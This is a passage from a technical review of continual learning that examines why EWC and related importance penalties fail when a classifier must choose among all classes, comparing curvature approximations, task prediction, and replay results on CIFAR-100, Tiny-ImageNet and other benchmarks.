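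This update is right for the beagle photograph, but it also changes the logits on cat photographs. It changes each row by a multiple of the beagle's features, so its effect on another image depends on how much the two images' features overlap. Suppose the beagle has features (1, 2), the Siamese cat has features (2, 1), and the learning rate is 0.1. The dot product of the two feature vectors is 4. On the cat photograph, the Siamese logit falls by 0.1 × 0.50 × 4 = 0.20 and the beagle logit rises by 0.1 × 0.85 × 4 = 0.34, so one update on a dog reduces the Siamese logit's lead over the beagle logit by 0.54.

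In a standard ResNet, features are never negative, so the overlap between the features of old and new images can't be negative either. Training on new images therefore changes the output rows in a way that can only lower old classes' logits on old images or leave them unchanged. These changes shrink once the network gives old classes almost no probability on new images, but there are no old images left in training to reverse the drop, which is the main source of recency bias.

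An importance penalty can limit only part of the change. In the example, 0.20 of the 0.54 comes from the Siamese row, which has an importance value. The other 0.34 comes from the beagle row, which has none, so even an infinitely strong penalty on the old rows would not reduce it.

Leaving the old rows unchanged raised fine-tuning's accuracy from 7.9% to 10.1% in the CIFAR-100 tests by Masana and colleagues. The gain was larger in their baseline with a frozen feature extractor, which scored 5.3% when they updated every row and 14.4% when they updated only the new ones. The downward push on old logits can therefore reduce accuracy considerably, but even without it, fine-tuning's accuracy is only about equal to the fraction of classes that belong to the last task.

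Recency bias also shows in the size of the weights. Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the output layer alone, on top of a frozen feature extractor. They write the logit of class $k$ as

$$o_k=\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert w_k\rVert\cos\alpha_k+b_k$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the angle between the features and the row, and $b_k$ is the added constant. A class with a long row or a large constant has an advantage on almost every image. After five tasks of two classes from CIFAR-10, the last two classes had clearly longer rows and larger constants than the others. Much of the gap in the constants came from training on the last task, which had reduced those of the two classes just before it.

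Removing the constants did not improve accuracy in those experiments. Layers that give every row the same length, or use only the angle, usually did better than the standard layer when new classes arrived. Among layers trained by gradient descent, the angle-only layer with frozen old rows did best. But equal lengths can't help when a new row points in the same direction as an old image's features, as in the four-point example, so these fixes address recency bias better than inter-task confusion.

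### The cost of not knowing the task

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, divide the problem in a way that allows a rough measurement. They use the same two factors as the Siamese cat example, the task and the choice within it, and take logarithms:

$$-\ln p_{\text{class}}=-\ln p_{\text{task}}-\ln p_{\text{within}}$$

For the misclassified Siamese cat, the loss of 1.44 consists of 1.13 for predicting the task and 0.31 for choosing between the two cats. Kim and colleagues prove that low losses on both parts are sufficient for a low class loss, and also necessary, because neither part can exceed the total. The result holds for any trained classifier, even one not designed to predict tasks. It describes what the trained network must do but doesn't provide a method for training it.

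They also relate task prediction to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising that an image belongs to none of the classes a model has learned. If each of $T$ tasks has a detector with a loss of at most $\delta$, they show how to combine the detectors into a task predictor with a loss of at most $T(e^{\delta}-1)$. With $\delta = 0.1$, this limit is 0.53 for five tasks, 1.05 for ten and 2.10 for twenty. The number of classes doesn't appear in the formula. The limit is a worst case, but their measurements follow a similar pattern.

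The clearest measurements come from HAT, a method that protects old tasks by masking the parts of the network they use. When the task is known, accuracy on old tasks barely drops. Each task has its own output layer, and when the task is unknown, the prediction is the class with the highest logit across all of them. The last column is the accuracy with the task unknown divided by the accuracy with it known, which is the share of correct within-task predictions that remain correct when classes from other tasks are included.

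| Dataset | Classes | Tasks | Task named (%) | Task not named (%) | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5 | 96.7 | 62.7 | 65% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 5 | 61.2 | 38.5 | 63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10 | 84.0 | 41.1 | 49% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 10 | 63.8 | 29.8 | 47% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20 | 85.0 | 25.6 | 30% |

Even with nearly perfect protection of old weights, the method keeps only about half of its successes over ten tasks. The share it keeps falls steadily as tasks are added but hardly depends on the number of classes. With five tasks, it is 65% for 10 classes and 63% for 200. For this method, choosing between tasks gets harder as the sequence grows, whereas a larger label set makes it harder to pick the right class within a task.

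Better task prediction recovers much of the loss without storing images. Kim and colleagues replaced HAT's usual training with CSI, an out-of-distribution detector that learns by treating rotated copies of the current images as unfamiliar examples. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 63.3%. Some of this gain came from better learning within tasks, where accuracy rose from 84.0% to 92.0%. If overall accuracy had stayed at 49% of within-task accuracy, that improvement would have raised it to only about 45%, so about 18 of the 22 points came from choosing the right task more often.

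CSI manages this because it gives each task's model some rough information about what lies outside the task. Kim and colleagues conclude that methods that only protect parameters, such as EWC, predict tasks poorly because their training does nothing to address images from outside the task. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023) argues that even a good general-purpose detector is not the best tool for predicting tasks, because it must handle any unfamiliar input, whereas a class-incremental learner can also use what it has learned about the other tasks.

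De Haan and colleagues tested a case where a penalty had almost nothing to protect. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and trained two small layers on top of a frozen, pretrained feature extractor. When they told the network which task each image came from, plain sequential training and EWC both scored 95.5%. When they did not, sequential training scored 19.6% and EWC 20.9%, about what a network would get by recognising only the last two classes. Both networks could still tell the classes within each task apart, and nearly all the errors came from choosing the wrong task.

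In that experiment, only about a fifth of the within-task successes remained correct across all classes, compared with 65% for HAT on the same dataset. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks. But HAT trains each task's outputs separately, so the push described above does not affect its old logits, whereas it does affect those in the shared output layer of de Haan and colleagues. Missing comparisons between tasks lower HAT's accuracy considerably, and recency bias probably accounts for much of the further loss with a shared layer.

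### Almost no curvature for classes that have not arrived

The beagle row of the output layer causes errors on cat images by giving them a high beagle logit. In theory, EWC could prevent this by penalizing the weight changes that raise that logit, but whether it includes such a penalty depends on how the designer sets up the output layer.

The output layer usually grows with each task. The penalty covers only changes to weights that existed when the old task ended, so it leaves out the new rows, which have no old value to return to and no importance. The estimate is correct to give them none, because the old task's loss doesn't depend on them.

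Some implementations instead create rows for all the classes at the start and include them in the softmax throughout, as van de Ven and colleagues did when they tested the exact Fisher on CIFAR-100. Every row then has an importance, but training on the old task has pushed the logits of the unused classes so low that the loss is almost flat there.

Take an old image whose correct logit leads a new class's logit by 8, and ignore all other classes. The new class has a probability of $e^{-8}/(1+e^{-8}) \approx 0.000335$. The curvature of the loss with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, which is also about 0.000335. If the new logit rises by 12, the quadratic term predicts an increase in the loss of

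$$\tfrac12\times 0.000335\times 12^2\approx 0.02$$

The new class now leads by 4, so the true loss is $\ln(1+e^{4})\approx 4.02$. A rise of 12 is plausible because images of the new class also start with the correct logit far below the old ones, and it has to rise a few points above them before the network is confident.

| Rise in the new logit | Probability of the old class afterwards | Increase predicted by the quadratic term | True increase in loss |
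|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 50% | 0.011 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 1.8% | 0.024 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 0.03% | 0.043 | 8.0 |

A larger $\lambda$ doesn't solve this. Multiplying the penalty by about 166 makes it correct for a rise of 12 but roughly 25 times too large for a rise of 4, which hardly affects the old image. The right multiplier also depends on the old class's initial lead, so each image would need a different one.

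More accurate importances or off-diagonal entries don't help either. The calculation already uses the exact Fisher. Computing it from the true label instead of the network's own predictions would reduce the predicted increase to about 0.000008, about 3,000 times smaller. Including the interactions between weights would leave the predicted increase at 0.02, because the full matrix gives that value for any change in the output rows that raises this one logit by 12. The quadratic describes the loss correctly near the weights where the old task ended, but the new task moves the network to weights where the loss behaves quite differently.

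This helps explain why van de Ven and colleagues got only 8.24% accuracy with the exact diagonal Fisher and all 100 classes in the softmax. Their penalty covered the rows of future classes, but it would have had almost no effect on them until the network was already close to misclassifying an old image.

### Can any penalty on the weights work?

De Haan and colleagues make the much stronger claim that no penalty on the parameters can prevent this failure, however well it captures the curvature of the old loss. They argue that the interference term in the gradient depends on the image. A beagle image pushes the Siamese cat logit down hard if the beagle resembles a Siamese cat, and barely affects it otherwise. A penalty depends only on the weights, so at any moment its gradient is the same for every image. One vector can't be the exact opposite of two different vectors, so no penalty can cancel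 the interference on every image.

That much is correct, and it holds for any differentiable function of the weights. But this generality is also the weakness of the argument. Consider the exact loss on all the old images, with every old and new class in the softmax:

$$R(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{old data}}\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The old images are fixed, so $R$ is a function of the weights alone. Adding it to the loss on the new images gives the loss for joint training on both tasks. The proof applies to both $R$ and EWC, since $R$ can't cancel the interference on each new image either. Yet joint training works. It reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10 with all classes to choose from in the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, compared with 20.9% for EWC.

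Cancelling the interference image by image is therefore unnecessary. It would even be harmful, because a photograph of a beagle should lower the Siamese logit on that photograph. The opposing gradient has to come from images of cats. De Haan and colleagues themselves state that training settles where the average gradient from the new images and the gradient of the penalty add up to zero. The interference still varies from image to image around this average, which they raise as an objection, but the same variation does no lasting damage in joint training.

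The two penalties differ in how strongly they resist a rise in the new logit. In the example above, once that logit has risen by 12, the exact old loss has a slope of 0.98. The quadratic has a slope of 0.000335 × 12, or 0.004, which is about 240 times smaller. Its slope would not reach 1 until the logit had risen by nearly 3,000.

EWC's derivation supports the same conclusion. If the model covers all the classes from the beginning, a penalty based on the exact old posterior loses no information. EWC loses information when it replaces that posterior with a Gaussian around the old weights. If the output layer grows instead, even the exact old posterior contains no information about the rows added later.

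Solving only one of these problems isn't enough. An exact copy of the old loss over only the old classes wouldn't depend on the new rows, so it wouldn't prevent old images from being classified as new classes. A quadratic over all the classes includes those rows but barely penalizes the changes that cause this misclassification. De Haan and colleagues also tried a penalty with the full Fisher matrix in a small two-task test, and it failed too. That result is consistent with either explanation, because the penalty is still a quadratic around the old weights.

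A suitable function $R$ exists, but it isn't easy to store. Computing it requires the old images or a substitute for them, and EWC is designed to work without either. The claim by de Haan and colleagues is therefore close to true in practice for penalties that consist of old weights and a fixed set of importances.

These penalties can still do better than EWC. MAS correctly classified at least 32% of old images after five tasks from the ImageNet subset, and EWC-DR at least 22% after ten tasks from CIFAR-100. Neither method compares old images with new classes during training or assigns importance to rows that haven't been added yet. But both hold the old features and old rows in place more firmly than EWC, which is apparently enough to classify a fair number of old images correctly.

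## Does a fuller curvature matrix repair class-incremental accuracy?

If EWC fails because it ignores interactions between parameters, including those interactions should raise its accuracy. Researchers have tried rotating the weights, using two small matrices per layer, using a single direction per task and, on one small network, using the full Fisher matrix. Most of these methods beat EWC's diagonal penalty, but the gains are usually modest when the network has to choose among all classes.

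### Rotating the weights before applying EWC

Liu and colleagues, in *Rotate your Networks*, keep EWC's penalty and change the coordinates in which it works. Take a layer that turns inputs $x$ into outputs $y = Wx$. Its Fisher matrix is roughly the product of two smaller ones, if the inputs are independent of the slopes at the outputs. One contains the average product of every pair of inputs, and the other the average product of every pair of slopes. The method finds a rotation for each that makes it close to diagonal, and adds the two rotations to the network as fixed layers on either side of the weights:

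$$y = U_2\,W'\,U_1\,x,\qquad W' = U_2^{\top}\,W\,U_1^{\top}$$

The layer's output stays the same, but EWC now computes importances for the entries of $W'$. The rotations change the coordinates of a whole layer's weights, just as taking the sum and difference did for the earlier pair of weights.

In a 100-weight layer of a digit classifier, the rotation raised the diagonal's share of the matrix's energy (a measure of its total size) from 40.8% to 74.4%. The method rotates each layer separately, so interactions between layers remain. After each task, it merges the rotations into the weights and calculates new ones.

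Liu and colleagues did not give the network the task identity at test time, so it had to choose among all classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent after two equal tasks.

| Dataset | Classes | EWC, old classes | EWC, new classes | Rotated EWC, old classes | Rotated EWC, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 85.8 | 92.8 | 91.6 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 23.5 | 51.5 | 30.2 | 54.7 |
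| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 53.3 | 45.2 |
| Stanford-40 (human actions) | 40 | 44.3 | 58.4 | 52.3 | 52.6 |

Rotation improves accuracy on the old classes of all four datasets. On the bird and action datasets it also lowers accuracy on the new classes by 3 to 6 points, so part of the improvement there comes from a stiffer penalty. The mean of old-class and new-class accuracy rises by 1 to 5 points, with the largest gain on CIFAR-100. The gain can be larger with four tasks. On Stanford-40, average accuracy after the last task was 23.0% with EWC and 37.2% with rotation, and accuracy on the first ten classes was 0% with EWC and 12% with rotation.

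These results are the best evidence for the usual explanation on 100 or more classes, but they came from pretrained networks. For CIFAR-100, a network pretrained on ImageNet supplied fixed features, and the penalty applied only to three layers above them. For birds and actions, training started from a pretrained network. Only the MNIST network started from random weights.

The MNIST experiments also tested which layers benefit from rotation. The best average accuracy, 93.1%, came from rotating every layer except the output layer. Rotating all layers gave at most 91.5%, and plain EWC gave 89.3%. The differences are uncertain because each setting had only three runs, but they give no sign that the interactions that mattered were in the output layer, whose size depends on the number of classes.

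### Two small matrices per layer

Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, store the two smaller matrices instead of using them to find a rotation. If $Q$ is the matrix for a layer's inputs, $H$ the one for its outputs and $\Delta W$ the change in its weights, the penalty for that layer is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)^{\top}(Q\otimes H)\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(H\,\Delta W\,Q\,\Delta W^{\top}\right)$$

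where vec stacks the weights into one long list and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. The right-hand side uses only the small matrices, so the program never has to build the large one. This is a Kronecker-factored penalty, named after the product $\otimes$. It includes interactions within a layer, approximately, and ignores those between layers.

The next table compares storage for one layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, not counting the copy of the old weights. The rank-1 penalty stores a single direction in weight space.

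| Penalty | Interactions included | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | None | 262,144 |
| Rotated diagonal | Many of those within the layer | 786,432 |
| Kronecker-factored | Approximate ones within the layer | 524,288 |
| Rank-1 | Those along one direction | 262,145 |
| Full matrix for this layer | All within the layer | 69 billion |

The two matrices need only modest memory even with a large label set. For an output layer with 512 features and 1,000 classes, they hold about 1.3 million numbers, 2.5 times as many as the layer has weights. Storage grows with the number of tasks if the penalty must be an exact sum over tasks, because the sum of two Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product.

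The Kronecker-factored penalty's gain over the diagonal one depends heavily on the test. On 50 permuted MNIST tasks, where the ten labels never change, a small network trained with the Kronecker-factored penalty kept an average accuracy above 90%, almost as high as a network trained on all the data together. The diagonal penalty did clearly worse, and no strength that Ritter and colleagues tried gave good accuracy on both the first task and the latest one.

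They also trained a network on five image datasets of ten classes each, with a separate output layer for each dataset, so the dataset each image came from was given. Average accuracy was 83.0% with EWC and 85.3% with Kronecker factors. Nearly all of the gain came from the last two datasets, where accuracy rose by 5 to 6 points. EWC's diagonal matrix preserved accuracy on the first three about as well, but left the network less able to learn the last two.

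Ritter and colleagues' only class-incremental test was disjoint MNIST, which has two tasks of five digits. The Kronecker factors gave a small improvement over the diagonal and worked best with a weaker penalty. On these ten classes, the setup and tuning of EWC changed its accuracy much more than the better matrix did. In 2017, Sang-Woo Lee and colleagues had reported just over 50% for EWC on this test, which is what a network gets by knowing only one of the two tasks. Ritter and colleagues got far better results from the same diagonal penalty after searching penalty strengths up to a million and lowering the learning rate to match, and Liu and colleagues reached 89% with a different network.

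### One direction per task, tested on 1,000 classes

A low-rank penalty keeps only the few directions in which the old loss rises most steeply. In the earlier two-weight example, the old loss rose by 1.9 for one move and 0.1 for the other. A rank-1 penalty along the steep direction estimates these rises as 1.9 and 0, while the diagonal penalty estimates both as 1. The rank-1 estimates are much closer to the true values in this case, but in a network with a million weights a rank-1 penalty leaves 999,999 directions unprotected.

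Wang and colleagues found that one direction dominates in diffusion models, so they built a penalty from the average gradient $\mu$ at the end of each task:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,c\,\big(\mu\cdot(\theta-\theta^*)\big)^2,\qquad c=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu\cdot g)^2\big]}{\lVert\mu\rVert^4}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient for one training image. The penalty needs one vector and one number per task, about the same storage as the diagonal. Using two to five directions did not improve results in tests on CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images.

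Their largest experiment used images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, with the classes divided into 20 tasks of 50. The model learned to generate images of each class. They scored it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. Forgetting is the rise in a task's FID from when the model learned the task to the end of training. In the runs marked "replay" in the table, a copy of the old model also generated images of earlier classes, and the new model learned to process them as the old one did.

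| Method | Average FID at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 265.9 | 67.9 |
| Diagonal penalty | 86.1 | 34.2 |
| Rank-1 penalty | 74.3 | 41.3 |
| Replay | 69.0 | 46.2 |
| Replay and diagonal penalty | 73.8 | 25.8 |
| Replay and rank-1 penalty | 48.5 | 15.2 |
| All classes together | 11.7 | – |

With replay, the rank-1 penalty produces much better images than the diagonal penalty. Without replay, the images are somewhat better but the model forgets more, so the large gain depends on training on images of old classes. Wang and colleagues used a strength of 15,000 for both penalties, although the penalties have different scales, and this may explain some of the diagonal penalty's worse results.

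The result is weak evidence about classification, despite the 1,000 classes. An image generator receives the class as an input, and its score depends on how well it draws that class. It never has to classify an image as a watch from an early task or a car from a later one, so inter-task confusion can't arise. Receiving the class helps the generator even more than receiving the task identity helps a classifier.

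A classifier's Fisher matrix may also differ from a diffusion model's. In late steps of the diffusion process, the largest direction accounted for roughly 99% of the Fisher's total curvature. In another kind of image generator, trained with a loss that has an extra term, it accounted for about 50%. Wang and colleagues conclude that this dominance of one direction depends on the squared-error loss that diffusion models use. Classifiers normally train with cross-entropy, so one direction may capture far too little of their curvature.

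### The full Fisher on a small network

De Haan and colleagues used the full Fisher matrix instead of an approximation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on two tasks from Split MNIST, with all classes in one output layer. With 784 input pixels and ten outputs, such a network has about 55,000 weights, so its full Fisher matrix has about 3 billion entries and needs 12 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

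They started each run from the same weights after the first task, then trained on the second task with no penalty, with EWC, with the full Fisher matrix in place of EWC's diagonal approximation, or with their own method. They adjusted training so that every method reached 90% accuracy on the new task after the same number of steps. Otherwise, a method that had learned less of the new task could appear better at retaining the first.

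This is the network in which the diagonal overlapped the full matrix by only 0.09, so it held less than 1% of the squared norm. The old task's loss still rose less with EWC than with no penalty, and it rose even less with the full Fisher. Leaving out the off-diagonal interactions therefore caused some of EWC's forgetting.

They also tracked the class-incremental loss, which is measured on images from both tasks with all the classes to choose from. This loss fell, levelled off and then rose as training continued, whether they used no penalty, EWC or the full Fisher. The full Fisher, which includes every interaction between weights, protected the old task better but did not make the network converge on a solution for both tasks.

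De Haan and colleagues explain the rise by the pressure that new images put on old logits, which differs from image to image and which no penalty on the weights can cancel. A short calculation points to a different cause. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the losses on old and new images over all classes, and $R$ the penalty. If training follows the slope of $L_B+R$ in very small steps, the class-incremental loss changes at the rate

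$$\frac{d}{dt}(L_A+L_B)=-\nabla(L_A+L_B)\cdot\nabla(L_B+R)$$

If the penalty had the same slope as $L_A$, the right-hand side would be the negative of a square, and the loss could never rise. The loss did rise, so the slopes must have differed, as they do when a quadratic penalty barely resists an increase in the new classes' logits.

The usual explanation fails this test, which is the most direct one, but the test uses only one easy dataset and two tasks. De Haan and colleagues show the results as curves without final accuracies. They also matched the methods on new-task accuracy instead of looking for the penalty strength that gives the best accuracy over all classes. A stronger full-matrix penalty might have reached higher overall accuracy, with somewhat lower accuracy on the new task.

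### A correction that depends on the image

The method of de Haan and colleagues, Equilibrium Fisher Control, stores the same diagonal Fisher as EWC but applies it to the activity of neurons instead of adding a penalty to the loss. For each new image, every neuron $k$ gets a preservation signal $\gamma_k$. To compute it, the method multiplies the activity arriving through each incoming weight by that weight's importance and by its distance from its old value, then adds up the results. A learning signal $\psi_k$ pushes the network's output towards the correct answer. Together they scale the neuron's ordinary output $f_k$:

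$$\phi_k = e^{\psi_k+\gamma_k}\,f_k$$

A feedback controller adjusts the learning signals until the activities settle and the output is close to its target, using as little control as possible. The weights change only after that, in a direction that reduces the control needed next time. Changes that disturb old knowledge require more control, so the network tends to learn the new image in other ways.

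Suppose two weights into a neuron have each moved by 0.5, their importances are 4 and 0.1, and the strength is 0.1. An image that activates only the first input, at a level of 1, produces a preservation signal of 0.2, which changes the neuron's output by about a fifth. An image that activates only the second input, at the same level, produces a signal of 0.005. EWC would pull on each weight just as hard for one image as for the other.

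The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The network chooses among all classes except in the last column.

| Method | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Split Tiny-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet, task named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 19.3 | 19.6 | 3.8 | 28.0 |
| EWC | 19.8 | 20.9 | 4.6 | 34.2 |
| Online EWC | 20.2 | 21.2 | 4.8 | 35.5 |
| SI | 19.7 | 19.8 | 4.7 | 35.5 |
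| Equilibrium Fisher Control | 51.4 | 50.2 | 8.8 | 37.2 |
| All tasks together | 98.2 | 92.2 | 60.0 | 82.0 |

With ten classes, the new method closes 41% to 42% of the accuracy gap between sequential training and joint training on all tasks. With the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, it closes only 9%. Its accuracy there is nearly twice that of EWC but more than 50 points below that of joint training.

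Changes in the image features can't explain this low score, because the features for Tiny-ImageNet, like those for CIFAR-10, came from a frozen, pretrained network. (The MNIST network had no pretraining.) Freezing the features makes the failure of EWC and SI easier to interpret, but it also means nobody has shown that the new method protects a deep network that learns its own features.

Better curvature probably doesn't explain the gains from de Haan and colleagues' method either. They argue that the interactions among neurons recover an approximation of the full Fisher, and in the two-task test the old task's loss did rise about as much with their method as with the full Fisher. Yet only their method converged on the class-incremental loss, so something other than protecting the old loss must have made the difference. The obvious candidate is that the correction varies with the image. The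 confusion matrices fit this account, since online EWC assigned nearly all digits to the last task, whereas their method made mistakes in both directions.

The proof that the method separates tasks has a gap. It assumes that every parameter direction that affects the loss on old images, computed over all classes, was already important when the old task ended. But the output rows of new classes either did not exist then or had almost no effect on the loss. The proof therefore does not rule out that training will raise a new class's logit on old images, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

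The method is also slow because the network has to settle before every update, and it has several extra settings to tune. De Haan and colleagues call it a proof of principle and say practical versions do not scale well to larger networks.

### Curvature that goes out of date

Even a penalty that includes every interaction between weights can become inaccurate, because curvature changes as the weights move. With two classes, for example, the curvature for the correct logit is about 25 times as large at 50% confidence as at 99%, but the stored importance stays the same.

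De Haan and colleagues suspect that this happened in their two-task test. The old task's loss rose by similar amounts with the full Fisher and with their own method, but accuracy on that task fell further with the full Fisher. Their method recalculates the interactions at the current weights, while the full Fisher was fixed at the end of the first task. Their method still relies on a stored diagonal, so it only partly avoids the problem.

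Ritter and colleagues tested the idea more directly. After each task, they recalculated every curvature matrix at the newest weights using the data from all earlier tasks, which continual learning normally doesn't allow. This made no significant difference on permuted MNIST. On the five image datasets, recalculating changed average accuracy from 82.7% to 82.6% with diagonal matrices and left it at 85.4% with Kronecker factors.

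This is fairly strong evidence that old estimates do little harm from one task to the next in those settings. It doesn't show whether estimates become harmfully outdated within a task, because even the recalculated matrices stayed fixed while the next task trained. Neither test was class-incremental. In the class-incremental benchmarks, EWC lost most of its accuracy on the first task while training on the second, so any damage from outdated curvature would have to occur during that second task.

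Yin and colleagues recalculate the Fisher continually while the new task trains, for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Their penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_t(\theta_t-\theta)^{\top}F(\theta)\,(\theta_t-\theta)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the set of weights at the end of old task $t$ and $F(\theta)$ is the full Fisher at the current weights. They argue that a network that has learned only classes 1 and 2 gives almost no probability to classes 3 and 4, so its Fisher contains little information about them. During the second task, the network assigns probability to all four classes, and the matrix becomes more informative.

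A fuller curvature matrix has been reported to give clear gains over earlier penalties on three graph datasets, in class-incremental tests without stored data. Because the old data are gone, the matrix has to be estimated from the new task's nodes. The estimate is correct for the current weights, but it measures how sensitive predictions on the new data are to weight changes, which may differ from the sensitivity of predictions on the old data.

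### Reaching 100 classes

None of these image experiments applies the full Fisher to a classifier with 100 classes. One reason is the matrix's size. The ResNet-32 used in the CIFAR-100 benchmarks has about half a million weights, so its full Fisher would have about 250 billion entries and take up about a terabyte. Another reason is that researchers often test new approximations where EWC already works. Li and colleagues compared Fisher estimates only in task-incremental learning because earlier work had found that EWC performed poorly in the other settings.

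However, a program can compute a full-matrix penalty from the gradients for individual old images, without storing the matrix. Storing the gradients for 500 images would take about one gigabyte for the ResNet-32. A sketch would take less space by replacing them with a few sums of the gradients with random signs, whose squares give the right penalty on average. With 500 gradients, the penalty would cover at most 500 directions out of half a million, but it would include the interactions between weights along those directions, even across layers.

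So far, the evidence on fuller curvature matrices with 100 or more classes comes from rotation, which gained 5 points on CIFAR-100 with pretrained features and only two tasks. Reversing the logits when computing importances added 19 points on ten tasks from the same dataset, with a network trained from scratch and a diagonal penalty. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results give no reason to expect that restoring interactions between weights would help more than changing the importances.

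## What changes when old examples or a pretrained network are available?

If EWC and SI fail mainly because training never compares old classes with new ones, a small store of old images should help more than a better penalty would. Masana and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by giving each method a fixed memory of 2,000 exemplars, about 4% of the training images.

### Adding 2,000 old images

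After ten equal tasks, the exemplars raise fine-tuning's accuracy from 10.1% to 37.9%, which closes about half of the gap to training on all the tasks together. EWC rises from 13.1% to 28.1%, and SI from 13.6% to 18.5%. Fine-tuning uses the same exemplars without a penalty, so the penalty now lowers accuracy by about 10 points for EWC and about 19 for SI.

Exemplars let the network learn to distinguish old classes from new ones, but they also give it more training on the old tasks. Fine-tuning's gain from exemplars reflects both effects. EWC's gain is better evidence of how much comparing old and new classes helps, because EWC already retained much of what the network had learned within each task. Its accuracy over all 100 classes still more than doubled when training batches included old images.

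The penalty does more harm as the sequence gets longer. EWC is 4 points behind fine-tuning after two tasks, 9 after five and 10 after ten, while SI is 9, 17 and 19 points behind. One possible cause, at least for EWC, is that the penalty holds the network to features that suited only the first few classes. This is likelier than a build-up of importances, because Masana and colleagues averaged EWC's old and new importances after each task instead of summing them.

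Their baseline with a frozen feature extractor supports this. Freezing is the extreme case of a penalty because it prevents any change to the features after the first task. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, with 2,000 exemplars throughout.

| Method | Ten equal tasks | 50 classes, then ten tasks of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 37.9 | 39.0 |
| EWC | 28.1 | 42.9 |
| SI | 18.5 | 27.4 |
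| MAS | 18.9 | 32.3 |
| LwF | 30.8 | 36.9 |
| Frozen features | 11.3 | 39.8 |
| All tasks together | 66.3 | 65.8 |

In the equal split, the first task has only ten classes, and features frozen after it are nearly useless for the other 90. EWC performs between freezing and fine-tuning. After a first task of 50 classes, frozen features do about as well as fine-tuned ones, and EWC beats both. Its 3.9-point lead over fine-tuning is much larger than the variation between runs.

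A large first task is not enough without exemplars. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* used the same layout and a larger network but stored no images, and EWC scored 11.5%.

SI and MAS score below fine-tuning in both layouts. After the large first task, their scores varied by 7 to 8 points from run to run, and Masana and colleagues report that some runs learned the later tasks poorly. Their penalties were apparently too strong.

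One table in the survey's appendix seems to contradict EWC's good result. It lists EWC at 23.6% and fine-tuning at 32.0% for the large-first-task layout with 20 exemplars per class. Elsewhere, Masana and colleagues report 41.7% for EWC and 37.5% for fine-tuning in the same setup. The table's figures closely match their results for the equal split, so its layout label is probably wrong.

EWC also works well with exemplars on VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs from which Masana and colleagues kept the 1,000 people with the most images. Their memory of 5,000 photographs held five per person by the end of the 25 tasks. Fine-tuning reached 68.8% accuracy, and LUCIR, a method designed to correct recency bias, reached 73.0%. EWC finished between them. The penalty therefore added at most 4.2 points, but EWC still classified more than two-thirds of the images correctly over 1,000 classes,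 even though the last task held only 4% of the classes. Features that distinguish some faces also help to distinguish others, so preserving them interferes little with learning new faces.

On ImageNet with 20 exemplars per class, EWC and fine-tuning both beat LUCIR, though the best method reached only 32.4%. Masana and colleagues don't give EWC's exact score.

### EWC and SI with other kinds of replay

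Alssum, Hammoud and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Less, Retain More*, added EWC and SI to three methods that store old images. Experience replay (ER) mixes the stored images into each batch. Dark experience replay (DER) also stores the logits the network gave each image and trains the network to reproduce them. DER++ uses both the stored logits and the true labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent after ten tasks, with a memory of 20 images per class.

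| Dataset and method | No penalty | With EWC | With SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: ER | 36.3 | 37.4 | 36.4 |
| CIFAR-100: DER | 51.9 | 25.0 | 50.4 |
| CIFAR-100: DER++ | 52.5 | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet: ER | 25.2 | 21.3 | 20.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet: DER | 35.7 | 17.6 | 16.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet: DER++ | 38.0 | 21.3 | 22.2 |

The result in the first row conflicts with that of Masana and colleagues, who found that EWC made fine-tuning with exemplars much worse on the same dataset. Penalty strength may explain the difference. Masana and colleagues began each task with a very strong penalty and weakened it only until the network could learn, whereas Alssum and colleagues used one fixed setting. In Alssum and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, EWC helped ER most when the memory was small, adding 2.6 points with 500 images and 1.1 with 2,000. These results come from a single random seed, so the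 smaller gains may be due to chance.

Adding EWC to DER or DER++ roughly halves their accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, it also raised DER's forgetting from 32 to 65 points, whereas too strong a penalty would reduce forgetting and hinder new learning. Alssum and colleagues tried two other penalty strengths with the smallest memory, and neither helped. They don't explain the result, so it is weak evidence about importance penalties.

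### Equal importances and a pretrained start

Pretraining gives a network useful features before the first task, without storing images from old tasks. In *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, Smith, Tian and colleagues compared networks with and without pretraining on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, split into ten equal tasks, and tested EWC against a uniform penalty, which gives every weight the same importance.

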